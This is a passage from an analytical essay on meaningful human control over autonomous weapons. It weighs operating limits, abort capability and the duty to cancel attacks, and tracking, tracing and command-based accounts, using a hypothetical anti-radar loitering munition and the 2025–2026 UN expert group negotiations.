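| 10 square kilometres for two hours | 18% | 86% |
| 2 square kilometres for half an hour | 1% | 10% |

This table partly supports the view. The narrow limits reduce the expected number of events by a factor of twenty whatever the rate is, so the operator can tell that they are safer without knowing the rate. But the operator needs to know the rate to judge whether the remaining risk is small enough. An operator who launches because they believe the risk is 1%, when it is 10%, has limited the effects without anticipating them.

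### The limits in the Geneva text

The Geneva negotiators put the same two conditions into legal language in their December 2025 rolling text. It prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law (IHL), the law governing conduct in armed conflict, requires in the circumstances. The "and" means that a weapon's effects must meet both conditions. A munition with a tiny warhead and an erratic sensor might fail the first even though its effects are limited, and a very large bomb might fail the second even though its effects are easy to anticipate.

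A separate paragraph listed ways for states to ensure human judgement and control. One was to make sure that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control the weapons' effects, including by restricting target types, duration, geographical scope and the number of autonomous engagements. Another was to keep the weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects. The negotiators had agreed to all this only provisionally, on the understanding that no part would be final until they had agreed on the whole text.

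Before the group's last session, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had turned the rolling text into a draft report. UNODA (2026), the United Nations' disarmament office, lists versions of that report from 7 July and 3 September before the final one. In an August paper on the July draft, the ICRC urged states to keep paragraph 32, the ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit, and paragraph 39(c), which required the weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its view, the two paragraphs put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The restriction to military objects had already been removed, and the ICRC wanted it restored but narrowed to objects that are military by nature.

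The list of operating limits shrank further during the session. On 1 September the chair proposed deleting the limit on the number of engagements because delegations did not agree that it was needed when the text already limited the scale of the operation. Turkey's delegate supported him, arguing that it is not practicable to fix the number in advance when several platforms operate together. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, replied that a system able to make unlimited engagements seemed neither lawful nor acceptable. Turkey's argument is sound for a navy under attack by an unknown number of missiles, but it is much less persuasive for a search over farmland, where a commander who cannot estimate how many strikes to expect has not anticipated the effects.

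The United States accepts part of this view in the same United Nations transcript. Its delegate said that armed forces have built automated measures of control into weapons for decades, that these measures give effect to human judgements about what the law requires, and that people could take them before using the weapon. But she rejected a proposal to permit indirect control only if people have determined that the attack will comply with the law. She argued that existing law requires good-faith judgements based on the information available at the time. The United States therefore asks for limits based on honest expectations, without a guarantee that those expectations are right.

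On 3 September the chair issued the revised draft. He explains in that day's United Nations transcript that he had removed the old paragraph 34, which dealt with manufacture and other matters, and renumbered the later paragraphs. He had also weakened a duty to ensure that people understand the weapon. Because this is difficult to ensure, the draft required only that they be able to understand it. He kept the terms about predictability and reliability, with clarifications, although some delegations objected that these were not agreed legal terms.

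The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the requirements of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability were no longer in it. The ban in paragraph 32 on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit seems to have remained. The chair did not list that paragraph among his main changes of 3 September, and in the United Nations transcript of the last day, Turkey still counts it among the paragraphs worded with "must".

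It is odd to drop predictability but keep anticipation, because people can hardly anticipate the effects of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. A government that takes the ban seriously would have to require predictability anyway, but the omission will make it easier for other governments to say that the report did not require it.

### Whether anyone can "determine" the circumstances of an attack

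Paragraph 25 of the adopted report defines the weapons that the rest of the report covers. According to legal scholar Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), it describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can find, choose and attack a target with deadly results "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari notes that in a network of sensors and weapons, the combination may change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to determine it in advance. An operator would then have trouble predicting the system's effects, because they could not be sure at launch which sensors would belong to it.

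The sharpest argument about paragraph 25 was over an exemption that excludes a weapon from the characterisation if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets themselves. Norway's delegate understood this to cover a vehicle with a known number plate, or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", but not three enemy soldiers in different parts of the battlefield.

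Brazil wanted the exemption to apply only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement. The chair had proposed "the moment of engagement", which Japan and China thought too precise. Britain proposed returning to "circumstances", and the United States suggested "timing of attack". Israel opposed mentioning the moment at all. Its delegate argued that a person who has chosen the target has already made the critical judgement.

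Singapore objected to the verb "determine" because it seems to imply direct control or influence, which nobody has over a sudden change in the weather or the actions of an enemy. A state can set parameters that keep a weapon within certain circumstances, but it cannot determine the exact circumstances in which the weapon will engage its target, "only the intended or expected circumstances". Singapore therefore proposed that people should determine the target and "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack". South Korea called this balanced and practical.

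Brazil replied that the change would defeat the purpose of the condition. Its delegate feared that states would exempt a range of autonomous weapons merely because somebody had chosen a target, even if the operators knew nothing about the circumstances of the attack. He had concluded from statements the day before that some delegations read the exemption this way.

The radar munition falls within paragraph 25 if its target profile matches a class of radars. The operator could instead load the individual signals of the three radars they have photographed. They would then have determined a specific group of targets, at least if the three belong to one formation, and the exemption might apply. But the crew could still tow one of the radars to the clinic at 14:40, and the munition would still follow it there.

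Singapore was right about the facts, since these weapons are difficult to control because actual circumstances can differ from expected ones. Brazil was also right about the consequence of the wording, and its worry would remain even if everyone took the anticipated circumstances into account, because a careful expectation can turn out false. Singapore's remark about parameters suggests a middle course. The operator cannot determine where the radar will be at 14:41, but they can instruct the munition to strike only if the radar is within 50 metres of its photographed position. This sets a condition for the strike without requiring the operator to know whether it will be met. It works only for conditions that the munition can measure, such as position. The munition's radar-seeking sensor cannot recognise a clinic or detect a ceasefire.

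On 4 September the chair explained for the record what "specific group of targets" means, but his statement did not cover circumstances.

The report then went to the Seventh Review Conference of the convention, which ended on 21 November 2026. JURIST reports that the parties gave the group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument and put off deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating binding rules, but the convention works by consensus. The conference's Swiss president called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty. The ban on effects that people cannot anticipate and limit therefore has no treaty of its own yet, though it largely restates duties that states already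 have under IHL.

### Limited harm and controlled harm

Suppose the operator has confined the munition to 2 square kilometres and half an hour. At 14:10 a school bus breaks down beside the radar, and at 14:12 the munition strikes, within every limit the operator set. Those limits restricted where and when the munition could strike, which made such a strike unlikely and ensured that there was only one. They did not determine whether the munition would strike once the bus was there, so it is hard to say that anyone controlled the strike.

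A supporter can reply that control does not require choosing every detail. An artillery officer controls an attack by picking an aim point such that a shell landing anywhere within the usual scatter would be acceptable, even though the officer does not control where in that scatter each shell lands. In the same way, an operator who would accept every strike that the limits allow does not need to know which one will happen, because an unforeseen event would only replace one acceptable outcome with another.

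This is a good reply where it applies, for example to a munition that can strike only warships, in a stretch of sea that civilian vessels cannot reach during the search. It covers much less on land, where a bus can break down beside almost any radar near a road, and no operator would accept a strike that hit the bus. If control requires every possible outcome to be acceptable, the operator has control almost nowhere that people live. Requiring only that unacceptable outcomes be improbable would give the operator control in many more places, but the claim to control would then depend on the rate of unforeseen events, and nobody knows that rate for kinds of events that nobody has imagined.

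Whether an effect was anticipated also depends on how it is described. Before launch, the operator can confidently anticipate one explosion at one transmitter somewhere in the area, but not that the same explosion may kill eleven patients in a clinic. The words "anticipated and limited" do not specify which description to use. Under the first, nearly every weapon with a small warhead and a timer would meet the requirement. The second is closer to the purpose of the law, which is to protect patients rather than areas of ground, but it would require the operator to know a great deal about what may come near a target.

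On this view, the operator's control in the radar example depends on whether they should have foreseen at launch, at 14:00, that a radar might end up at the clinic. The crew's move there at 14:40 is not itself a loss of control. The operator knew, or could have learned, that crews tow these radars and that the area contained a clinic. They could therefore have foreseen that a radar might be towed there, though not when, and could have excluded the clinic's surroundings from the search. If they did not, they lacked control over that strike from launch. The same reasoning applies to the weather station, which was there all along with its radar switched off.

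Suppose nobody could have known about the clinic because doctors set it up in a barn at 14:20. Whether the operator had control then depends on how strictly one reads the view. On the strict reading, the operator lacked control because the limits allowed a strike that the operator would never have accepted. On the looser reading, the operator had control if such events were rare, and the patients were victims of a risk that the operator had deliberately taken and kept small.

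The ceasefire case is uncomfortable for this view on either reading. The munition keeps searching for military radars in open fields, and destroying one is exactly the effect the operator anticipated. By this standard, the operator remains in control until 16:00, even if they are desperate to stop the attack. IHL adds a duty to cancel or suspend certain attacks when circumstances change, but the limits alone give the operator no means of doing so. They only ensure that the munition has thirty minutes left to search after the ceasefire rather than nine hours.

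## The view that a human must be able to intervene during execution

On the third view, somebody must be able, until shortly before the strike, to see that conditions have changed and stop the attack. The ceasefire shows why limits set in advance may not be enough. By 15:31 everyone in the command post has heard the news, but if the munition has no radio, it may still kill a radar crew at 15:50.

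Supporters can accept every argument for operating limits and still want a human to be able to intervene. Limits make trouble rarer, and a person watching can deal with some of the trouble that remains, including events that nobody thought to list. Foresters who clear a firebreak, for example, still stand along its edge with hoses during the burn, because the wind may carry an ember across.

### The human as a safeguard

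*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) gives people three roles. As a "fail-safe actor", a person prevents a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive harm. As an "accountability attractor", the person has enough control for a court to hold them criminally responsible if the attack breaks the law. As a "moral agency enactor", the person ensures that no machine makes decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

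A human's role as a fail-safe matters most when events diverge from the plan. The argument for it depends more on what kinds of mistakes machines make than on how often they make them. Researchers have tricked image-recognition systems into classifying school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles, mistakes that hardly any soldier would make. So even if a weapon made fewer errors overall than soldiers do, a person watching it might still catch some of its errors. The relevant comparison is between the weapon alone and the weapon with a person watching it. The watcher helps only if people do intervene in time, which experiments would have to test.

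Amoroso and Tamburrini also borrow a test of control from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich. Under this test, commanders control an outcome if they can give an order that would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if the outcome would not happen without that order. To claim control, a commander must be confident that the real battlefield resembles the imagined one in every way that matters. They think this confidence is often misplaced with the Harpy NG, because an enemy can quickly move a radar from empty ground to a site near a school or hospital.

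This is nearly what happens at 14:40. No launch order given at 14:00 would reliably lead to a strike that spares civilians, because the crew might tow the radar anywhere. An abort order at 14:41 would keep the patients safe from the munition wherever the radar stood. The abort order gives the operator control over whether the munition kills patients, but not over whether it destroys the radar.

The same article criticises the Dutch government's position that commanders can exercise meaningful control at the planning stage. Amoroso and Tamburrini partly accept this for known targets that can be mapped with reasonable certainty. They reject it for a weapon that searches for targets of opportunity among civilians. The state owes those civilians a duty of care, but once the weapon is in the air, nobody acting for the state can affect what happens to them.

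### Five levels of supervision

In an earlier report for ICRAC, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapted a five-level scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. Combined with the exceptions in their later article, it gives this scheme:

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
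| L2 | A program suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| L3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve the attack | If people chose the target during planning, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas |
| L4 | A program selects and attacks, but a person can override it | For purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming missiles |
| L5 | A program selects and attacks with no human involvement after activation | Not as a rule |

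States would have to agree on each exception to the default and write it as an if-then rule that specifies the weapon's purpose, where it will operate and how it works. For example, if a weapon only defends against objects, in fairly predictable surroundings, then L4 is enough. That would cover Iron Dome, the Israeli system that shoots down rockets. Loitering, learning during use and operating in swarms make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of L1 or L2.

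If the operator falls asleep, an attack cannot go ahead at L3, where a person is in the loop, but it can at L4, where a person is only on the loop. When people have chosen the target in advance, the L3 operator's only remaining task is to confirm, just before the strike, that nothing in the area has changed in a way that could make the attack unlawful.

The radar munition would fail this test even with a perfect radio link, because an abort command provides only L4 control. It should be controlled at L1 or L2, since it is an offensive weapon that loiters and searches for whatever matches its target profile.

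Under the model, limits might be enough to make L5 acceptable in one case, where they restrict the area and time so tightly that people can reliably trace each targeting decision to a human. For example, a person who fires a salvo at one line of tanks has chosen those tanks, even if the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same one. Amoroso and Tamburrini are more doubtful about the Brimstone, a British missile that can search a designated box for targets. An early version could only work this way, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick out the target with a laser. This view therefore differs from the previous one partly on how small the box must be.

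### What an abort command needs

An abort command alone gives a supervisor little control. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* lists three things that a supervisor must have: awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism for doing so, such as a communication link. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Human Rights Watch stressed the need for time at the online meeting in May 2025, arguing that the value of a "kill switch" depends on how long the operator has to use it. Human Rights Watch also wanted people to exercise control at the time of the attack, not long before, because they have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in conditions that change quickly.

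Even with the same abort button, the time an operator has to intervene depends heavily on what they can see. Suppose the munition detects the radar beside the clinic at 14:52 and takes twenty seconds to dive. If a second drone is filming the whole area, the operator has had twelve minutes to notice that the radar has moved. If the only video comes from the munition's nose, they have twenty seconds to recognise a clinic from above and abort. An operator who supervises forty munitions may have even less time.

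### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

The strongest legal support for this view is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The article requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In the strike beside the clinic, the operator would have to weigh the expected harm to patients against the military advantage of destroying the radar. In the weather station case, the operator would only have to realise that the target was civilian.

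The article does not specify to whom the facts must become apparent. On a narrow reading, it binds only people who learn of the problem and can act. An operator with no video at 14:41 would then not have breached it, because the facts had not become apparent to them. On a broad reading, the armed forces must also ensure that somebody can notice and respond.

Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, comes close to the narrow reading. He points out that some attacks, such as firing a field cannon, are impossible to cancel once they have begun, and says that those responsible must keep applying the law until launch. He also argues that the rules on precautions require an analysis rather than human judgement, and that a machine might one day do this analysis as well as a person or better. He quotes a 2019 American statement that existing treaties are not intended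 to increase human control for its own sake.

Yet Jensen also maintains that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using evidence that it receives from outside or develops itself. The radar munition would find this standard hard to meet because its sensor cannot recognise a clinic, so it depends on an operator or some other outside source. If the enemy jams the link, it has neither kind of evidence. Jensen thus disagrees with supporters of human intervention mainly about who or what must notice that an attack should stop.

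The ICRC takes the broad reading, arguing that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own because the duty to cancel the attack continues afterwards. Commanders must gather information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. Designers must enable the user to monitor the circumstances and deactivate the weapon in time. A weapon that does not allow this must have an effective means of destroying or neutralising itself, and a backup that deactivates it.

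"Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account. The ICRC applies this test to the choice of weapon as well as its use. If the radar operator could have used a munition with a working abort command, they may not be excused because the one they launched had none. This answers a serious objection to the narrow reading, that an army could avoid the duty to cancel by buying weapons without cameras or radios.

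The narrow reading seems slightly better on the wording of Article 57(2)(b) alone, because the duty begins only when a problem becomes apparent. The broad reading rests mostly on a neighbouring provision that requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. Together, the two provisions support a duty to keep a means of intervention where feasible. This is weaker than a rule that somebody must always be able to intervene.

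### When an attack begins

The duty to cancel an attack applies only when one is planned or under way, so it also depends on what counts as one attack. Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any violent act against the enemy, even a defensive one. That definition is easy to apply to a rifle shot, but it does not settle whether a munition that searches from 14:00 to 16:00 is attacking for the full two hours or only during its final dive.

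If the attack begins at launch and the duty to cancel ends at that point, as Jensen's account suggests, the operator has no duty under Article 57(2)(b) at 14:41. If the attack begins only when the sensor picks out a target, the attack on the radar beside the clinic starts at 14:52. The operator could then have known about the clinic for twelve minutes before there was an attack to suspend, although they would presumably have to cancel an attack they could see coming. Strangely, this reading also means that an attack can begin when no human is acting.

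The ICRC avoids that result by treating each engagement of a specific person or object as a separate attack that starts when a human activates the weapon. Strikes on three radars would be three attacks, all starting at 14:00. The ICRC draws support from a CCW protocol on landmines, under which several rules that normally apply to attacks take effect when soldiers lay a mine, not when somebody steps on it. On this reading, the duty to cancel covers the whole two hours. The user must also assess at 14:00 every strike that might follow, taking into account reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances.

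Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the operator cannot finish verifying a target when activating the weapon. The law requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. In his view, that duty concerns the actual object that the weapon will strike, so it remains in force until someone or something has identified the object. An operator who activates a weapon at 14:00 can verify that radars of a given type are military, but not that the source of a signal at 15:12 is one of them. The proportionality assessment must also wait, because it applies only to attacks on military objectives.

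This supports the case against relying on advance control, but it does not prove that a person must do the remaining work. Sari divides verification into gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the particular object. He examines how operators and machines might share these tasks. Supporters of human intervention must still show why a machine could not do its share during the attack.

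Whether strikes count as one attack or several also affects how much harm the law permits. Some states assess military advantage across an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts that when a force sends loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defence system, it may consider what each strike contributes to that larger aim. Destroying the radar beside the clinic would then count for more than the loss of one radar by itself. The operator who sees the clinic at 14:41 must still weigh that advantage against the expected harm to patients, so the law might allow a strike that the operator would rather stop.

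### Shells and missiles that nobody can recall

Artillery crews cannot call back a shell, but few people think artillery is outside human control. If control always required the ability to intervene, nobody could control a rifle bullet. Horowitz and Scharre observe, in a passage Jensen quotes, that projectile weapons have been impossible to abort after launch since the first person threw a rock in anger.

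The best reply is that an autonomous weapon leaves more undecided at launch, and for longer. A gunner whose shell flies for thirty seconds has to be right about one place for that long, whereas the radar operator has to be right about 10 square kilometres for two hours, without knowing which object the munition will strike, or where or when. The ICRC argues that this uncertainty creates legal difficulties that are absent, or less severe, when the user applies force to a specific target at a specific time and location.

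The reply works less well for a cruise missile that flies for two hours towards a bridge and cannot receive commands. Its operator's information goes out of date as quickly as the radar operator's. A bus may drive onto the bridge, or a ceasefire may begin. But here the target and its location are fixed, so planners can reduce the need to intervene, though not remove it, by studying the bridge closely and perhaps choosing an hour when it is usually empty.

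Supporters of intervention should probably accept this and say that the missile is also under weaker control than one that its operator can redirect. The need for intervention then becomes a matter of degree rather than a universal requirement. The longer the time, place or target of an attack remains undecided, and the more civilians could come near, the more important it is that somebody can stop it. This view fits both the rifle bullet and the radar munition, and it is close to how Amoroso and Tamburrini vary the level of control.

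Lawmakers have previously dealt with weapons that cannot be recalled. The ICRC cites a 1907 convention on naval mines, which included rules requiring mines to become harmless if their users lost control of them. Unanchored contact mines had to do so within one hour.

### What states said about continuous control

Before the GGE's online meeting of 28 May 2025, its chair asked states whether IHL always requires direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages a target, and whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, for instance beforehand. The chair also asked which factors should determine how much control is necessary, and when.

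In Varella's account, Australia, Brazil, France and Germany said that direct control is not always necessary. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects its target. France also emphasised the earlier stages, but said operators must be able to monitor the weapon's reliability and that some situations would require them to deactivate it, when feasible. Russia listed timely intervention and deactivation among several possible forms of control and wanted each state to choose its own.

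Mexico wanted users to be able to intervene when the situation on the ground has changed, which is the central demand of this view. Austria insisted that control is always necessary, including during the engagement. It added that "indirect" describes a different quality of control and does not necessarily mean control exercised earlier. It also cited Article 57(2) to show that human control was close to existing law, but the United States replied that no rule of treaty or customary law had developed in that way.

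Turkey returned to the issue on 4 September 2026, as the GGE was finishing its report. In a reservation recorded in a United Nations transcript, its delegate said the text did not require "constant direct human control" at every phase. Turkey also understood one paragraph on human control to permit autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had already authorised. It noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and that accepting the report did not mean accepting its contents as settled customary law. Article 57(2)(b) of the Protocol therefore does not bind Turkey as a treaty rule, but the ICRC considers the article's duty to cancel or suspend attacks part of customary law, which would bind Turkey anyway.

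Turkey was rejecting a demand that few others had made. Even the ICRC told the 2025 meeting that people need not have direct physical control at all times, provided they retain control over the weapon's effects. An operator can have an abort command available for two hours without ever steering the munition. Mexico and Turkey disagree more seriously about whether such a command must exist, since Turkey's reference to previously authorised parameters could cover a weapon that nobody can stop.

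### The radar example, with and without a radio link

While the link works, the operator is in control at 14:40 if they can learn of the clinic and abort in time, whether or not they actually look. An operator who ignores a clear picture of the clinic has control and fails to use it. But if the video could never have shown the clinic, the operator lacks control over that strike, even if they are able to abort it. Likewise, if forty seconds and a clear view of the dome are enough for a trained person to recognise the weather station, the operator was in control and made a mistake.

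The view is most convincing in the ceasefire case. The operator hears the news at 15:30, sends the abort command and the search ends. This does not require the operator to have predicted the ceasefire or the munition to detect it.

If the enemy jams the link at 14:30, then on this view the operator loses control at that moment, ten minutes before anyone moves a radar. The operator lacks control even if the crew never moves and the munition destroys all three radars in their empty fields as planned. A driver on black ice also loses control before needing to brake, so this verdict is consistent, even if it sounds harsh.

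Deciding what the munition should do after it loses the link is harder. If it continues, it has dropped from L4 to L5. If it ditches, any enemy with a jammer can defeat it, and air-defence crews are among those most likely to have one. ICRC (2016) listed operation in "communications denied" environments among the military reasons for wanting autonomy. Strictly requiring that a human be able to intervene would therefore rule out some of the missions for which armed forces most want these weapons.

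As a compromise, the operator could instruct the munition before launch to search for ten more minutes after losing contact and then ditch. In this example, the search would end at 14:40, although the munition might already have struck a radar while nobody could stop it. The compromise resembles the old rule for drifting mines and the ICRC's demand for self-neutralisation. But it is a limit set in advance, so after contact is lost, supporters of intervention have to rely on the kind of control they considered insufficient.

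## The view that control can extend to events the operator did not anticipate

When the enemy jams the radio link, the operator can no longer call the munition off, and the limits set at 14:00 may still permit a strike the operator would never accept. Some writers think the operator could be in control even then, depending on how the munition would behave in a situation nobody had described to it. A group of philosophers holds that people control a machine as long as it responds to their reasons. Some military writers would replace control with command, the relationship between an officer and a subordinate who is out of reach.

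### Tracking: what the machine would have done

Either of two robots could spray the farmer's field until noon. Both spray whatever looks like a weed, but the second also has a heat sensor and stops if a person comes within 20 metres. On a morning when nobody comes that close, they behave identically. If a family had sat down nearby to picnic, though, only the second would have stopped.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) treat this difference as essential to control. Their tracking condition requires a system to be demonstrably "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances", however many layers of hardware and software separate people from the effects. The farmer has a reason not to spray people, and the robot with the heat sensor is responsive to that reason even on mornings when nobody comes, in the sense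 that it would behave differently if somebody did.

The idea adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. They hold people responsible for an action only if the process behind it would have responded to strong reasons to act otherwise. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see an injured person in the street and recognise a strong reason to go out, yet stay indoors because of the phobia. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count a machine as part of the process by which its users act. A machine that would carry on however strong the reasons to stop therefore makes that process unresponsive to reasons, much as the phobia does.

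They borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to make the condition precise. A television viewer leaves a Wimbledon final to make coffee when Roger Federer is about to win. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to a recording of the previous year's final, which Federer won against the same opponent. The viewer returns, sees Federer serve for the match in the recording, and switches off, convinced that he has won this year's final. Play then resumes and Federer wins. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge in Nozick's sense, because the viewer would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

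A machine has to pass this kind of test twice, once for facts and once for reasons:

- If people were in the field, the robot would detect them, and if nobody were there, it would not report anyone.
- If those people gave the farmer a reason to stop, the robot would stop. If they did not, perhaps because they were technicians in protective suits who had come to measure the spray, it would carry on.

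A machine's good record does not show that it responds to the right features of a situation. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by using the background. Most wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so the classifier would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

Tracking can extend control to unanticipated events because one reason applies to many events. The farmer does not have to anticipate a picnic, a lost child or a walker asleep in the long grass, provided the robot responds to people. Someone still has to anticipate the reason, but there are far fewer reasons to anticipate than events.

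It is less clear how far from the expected situation the robot must still behave well. No machine responds correctly in every situation, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that designers may need to set a reliability threshold for each purpose. They also allow designers to simplify the surroundings instead of improving the machine, for instance by giving automated cars separate lanes so that they never meet a cyclist. A good fence would similarly make up for the robot's missing heat sensor. Tracking can therefore use operating limits, but it shares their main difficulty, since somebody must judge which situations are likely enough to matter.

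### Tracing: somebody who understands

A machine could respond to reasons that nobody involved understands or accepts as their own, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add the condition of tracing. At least one person who helps design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may justifiably hold the system's conduct against them.

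The term "tracing" comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk to make responsible decisions at the moment of a crash, but their responsibility for it traces back to their decision to drink before driving.

Tracing can fail even when everyone is competent at their own job. Suppose an engineer knows that the munition's target profile matches a weather radar but assumes that commanders will check for such matches. The commander accepts responsibility for every strike but believes that the profile matches only military radars. Neither person has all the necessary understanding, although they have it between them, so the munition is outside meaningful human control.

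Neither condition requires a human decision shortly before each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with the scholar Roorda, who argued that proper NATO targeting procedures before deployment could be enough. But they doubt that procedures alone would give commanders the necessary understanding. Among other things, a general would have to judge the weapon's accuracy, its operators' training, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, and the chance that the enemy could tamper with its software. In 2018 they also thought that existing robots did not respond to the relevant reasons well enough to start attacks unsupervised in unstructured surroundings.

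### Immediate intentions and distant plans

A bus passenger controls where they end up without deciding when the bus brakes. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) explain this by placing reasons on a scale of how closely they bear on what a machine does. The intention to brake now is at the near end. The plan to get home is further away, and traffic laws and social values are further still. An engineer's intention to steer a Mars rover away from a crater is also at the near end, even though the rover responds about 14 minutes later, because delay alone does not make a reason distant.

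A machine can respond well to a person's immediate reasons for acting and badly to their more distant ones. In 2016 a Tesla driving on "autopilot" hit a lorry that its sensors had failed to recognise, and the driver died. The car did respond to his immediate intentions, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But it responded poorly to his more distant aim of arriving safely, because it did not detect the lorry and did not slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings to pay attention.

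The radar munition has the same weakness. It is extremely good at carrying out the immediate instruction to destroy radars in the area. But the operator gave that instruction to win a war without killing patients, and nothing in the munition responds to either purpose.

### Whose reasons count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require an autonomous system to respond to human reasons but do not specify whose. A car that keeps to the speed limit against its driver's wishes can still be under meaningful human control, because it responds to legislators' reasons. People have to decide for each use whose reasons take priority, and they may disagree.

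This openness has the uncomfortable result that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even in an unlawful attack. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law of war but uses it anyway to gain an advantage. According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the weapon meets both conditions for control, because it serves the commander's reasons and the commander understands it. They accept this result because they never claimed that control makes the use of a weapon right.

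Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues instead that a system must track normative reasons, the considerations that count for or against an action. The commander's desire for an advantage explains the unlawful attack but does not justify it. This view is probably the better guide to what engineers should build. But it is an odd account of control, because a weapon that refused an order for excellent reasons could be under human control even if nobody involved wanted it to refuse.

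Veluwenkamp also finds that the tracking account conflicts with moral theories in which everybody has the same reasons, including many forms of consequentialism. The conflict seems to arise because tracking is supposed to help identify who is responsible. If the only reason to spare the clinic is shared by everybody, a weapon's response to that reason does not single out the operator, the engineer or anyone else.

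### Four properties for designers

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, translate tracking and tracing into four properties that designers can work on. They begin with the "operational design domain", the car industry's term for the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated car can drive itself. They then add a moral limit, so that a moral operational design domain covers only what a system both can and ought to do. People can use a hammer as a weapon, for example, but they ought to use it on nails.

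| Property | What it requires | How the radar munition compares |
|---|---|---|
| A moral operational design domain | Designers state where the system can and ought to operate, and the system stays within those bounds | The profile, area and duration are explicit, but they do not exclude a radar beside a clinic |
| Compatible representations | People and machine have compatible models of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits | The operator thinks about radars and patients, while the munition represents only signals and positions |
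| Ability and authority | Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability | Once the enemy jams the link, the operator may be responsible for a strike they cannot stop |
| Explicit links between human decisions and machine actions | People know they are responsible when they make morally significant decisions, and investigators can trace each action back to such a decision | A launch record links every strike to the operator, but the operator may not have known what the profile matches |

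Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a system is not under meaningful human control if it completely lacks even one of these four properties. Having all four to some degree does not guarantee control, and they do not specify how much of each is enough in a given setting.

The property of ability and authority reintroduces human intervention, because Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want the relevant people to be able to influence a system throughout its operation and bring it back within its moral bounds. They expect those bounds to remain unclear, because people disagree about morals and many things that matter cannot be quantified. They want humans, not machines, to decide when to depart from the bounds. That is sensible for a car with an alert driver, but nobody can decide the unclear cases for a munition beyond radio contact, and unanticipated events are likely to be among those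 cases.

### Command at a distance

Armies have long relied on soldiers their commanders could not reach. In mission command, which dates back about 150 years to the Prussian army, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve, why, and how much risk to accept, but lets them decide how. The commander's intent is a short statement of the purpose, method and desired end state. When the plan no longer fits, subordinates are expected to show "disciplined initiative" by acting on their own judgement within that intent.

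Suppose a captain orders a lieutenant to hold a bridge until nightfall so that the enemy cannot cross the river. The lieutenant arrives to find that the water has dropped and enemy trucks are fording the river a kilometre upstream. Staying at the bridge would follow the order but let the enemy cross, so a good lieutenant moves to the ford. Few officers would say that the captain had lost command, even though the captain never thought of the ford.

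In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) recalls that a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster at the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War. Yet she expects orders for machines to be more detailed than orders for people, because a human subordinate can interpret a brief order and carry it out. She proposes an advance control directive, a document that authorises what a system may do while nobody can intervene. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatments they would refuse if they became unable to decide.

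The planning follows eight functions of command that the historian Martin van Creveld described. For the radar munition, it might go like this:

1. Staff gather information about their own forces, the enemy, the terrain and the likely weather.
2. They build a simulation of the battlefield with the munition in it.
3. The commander runs scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down events that are too fast for people to follow, and speed up long searches in which little happens.
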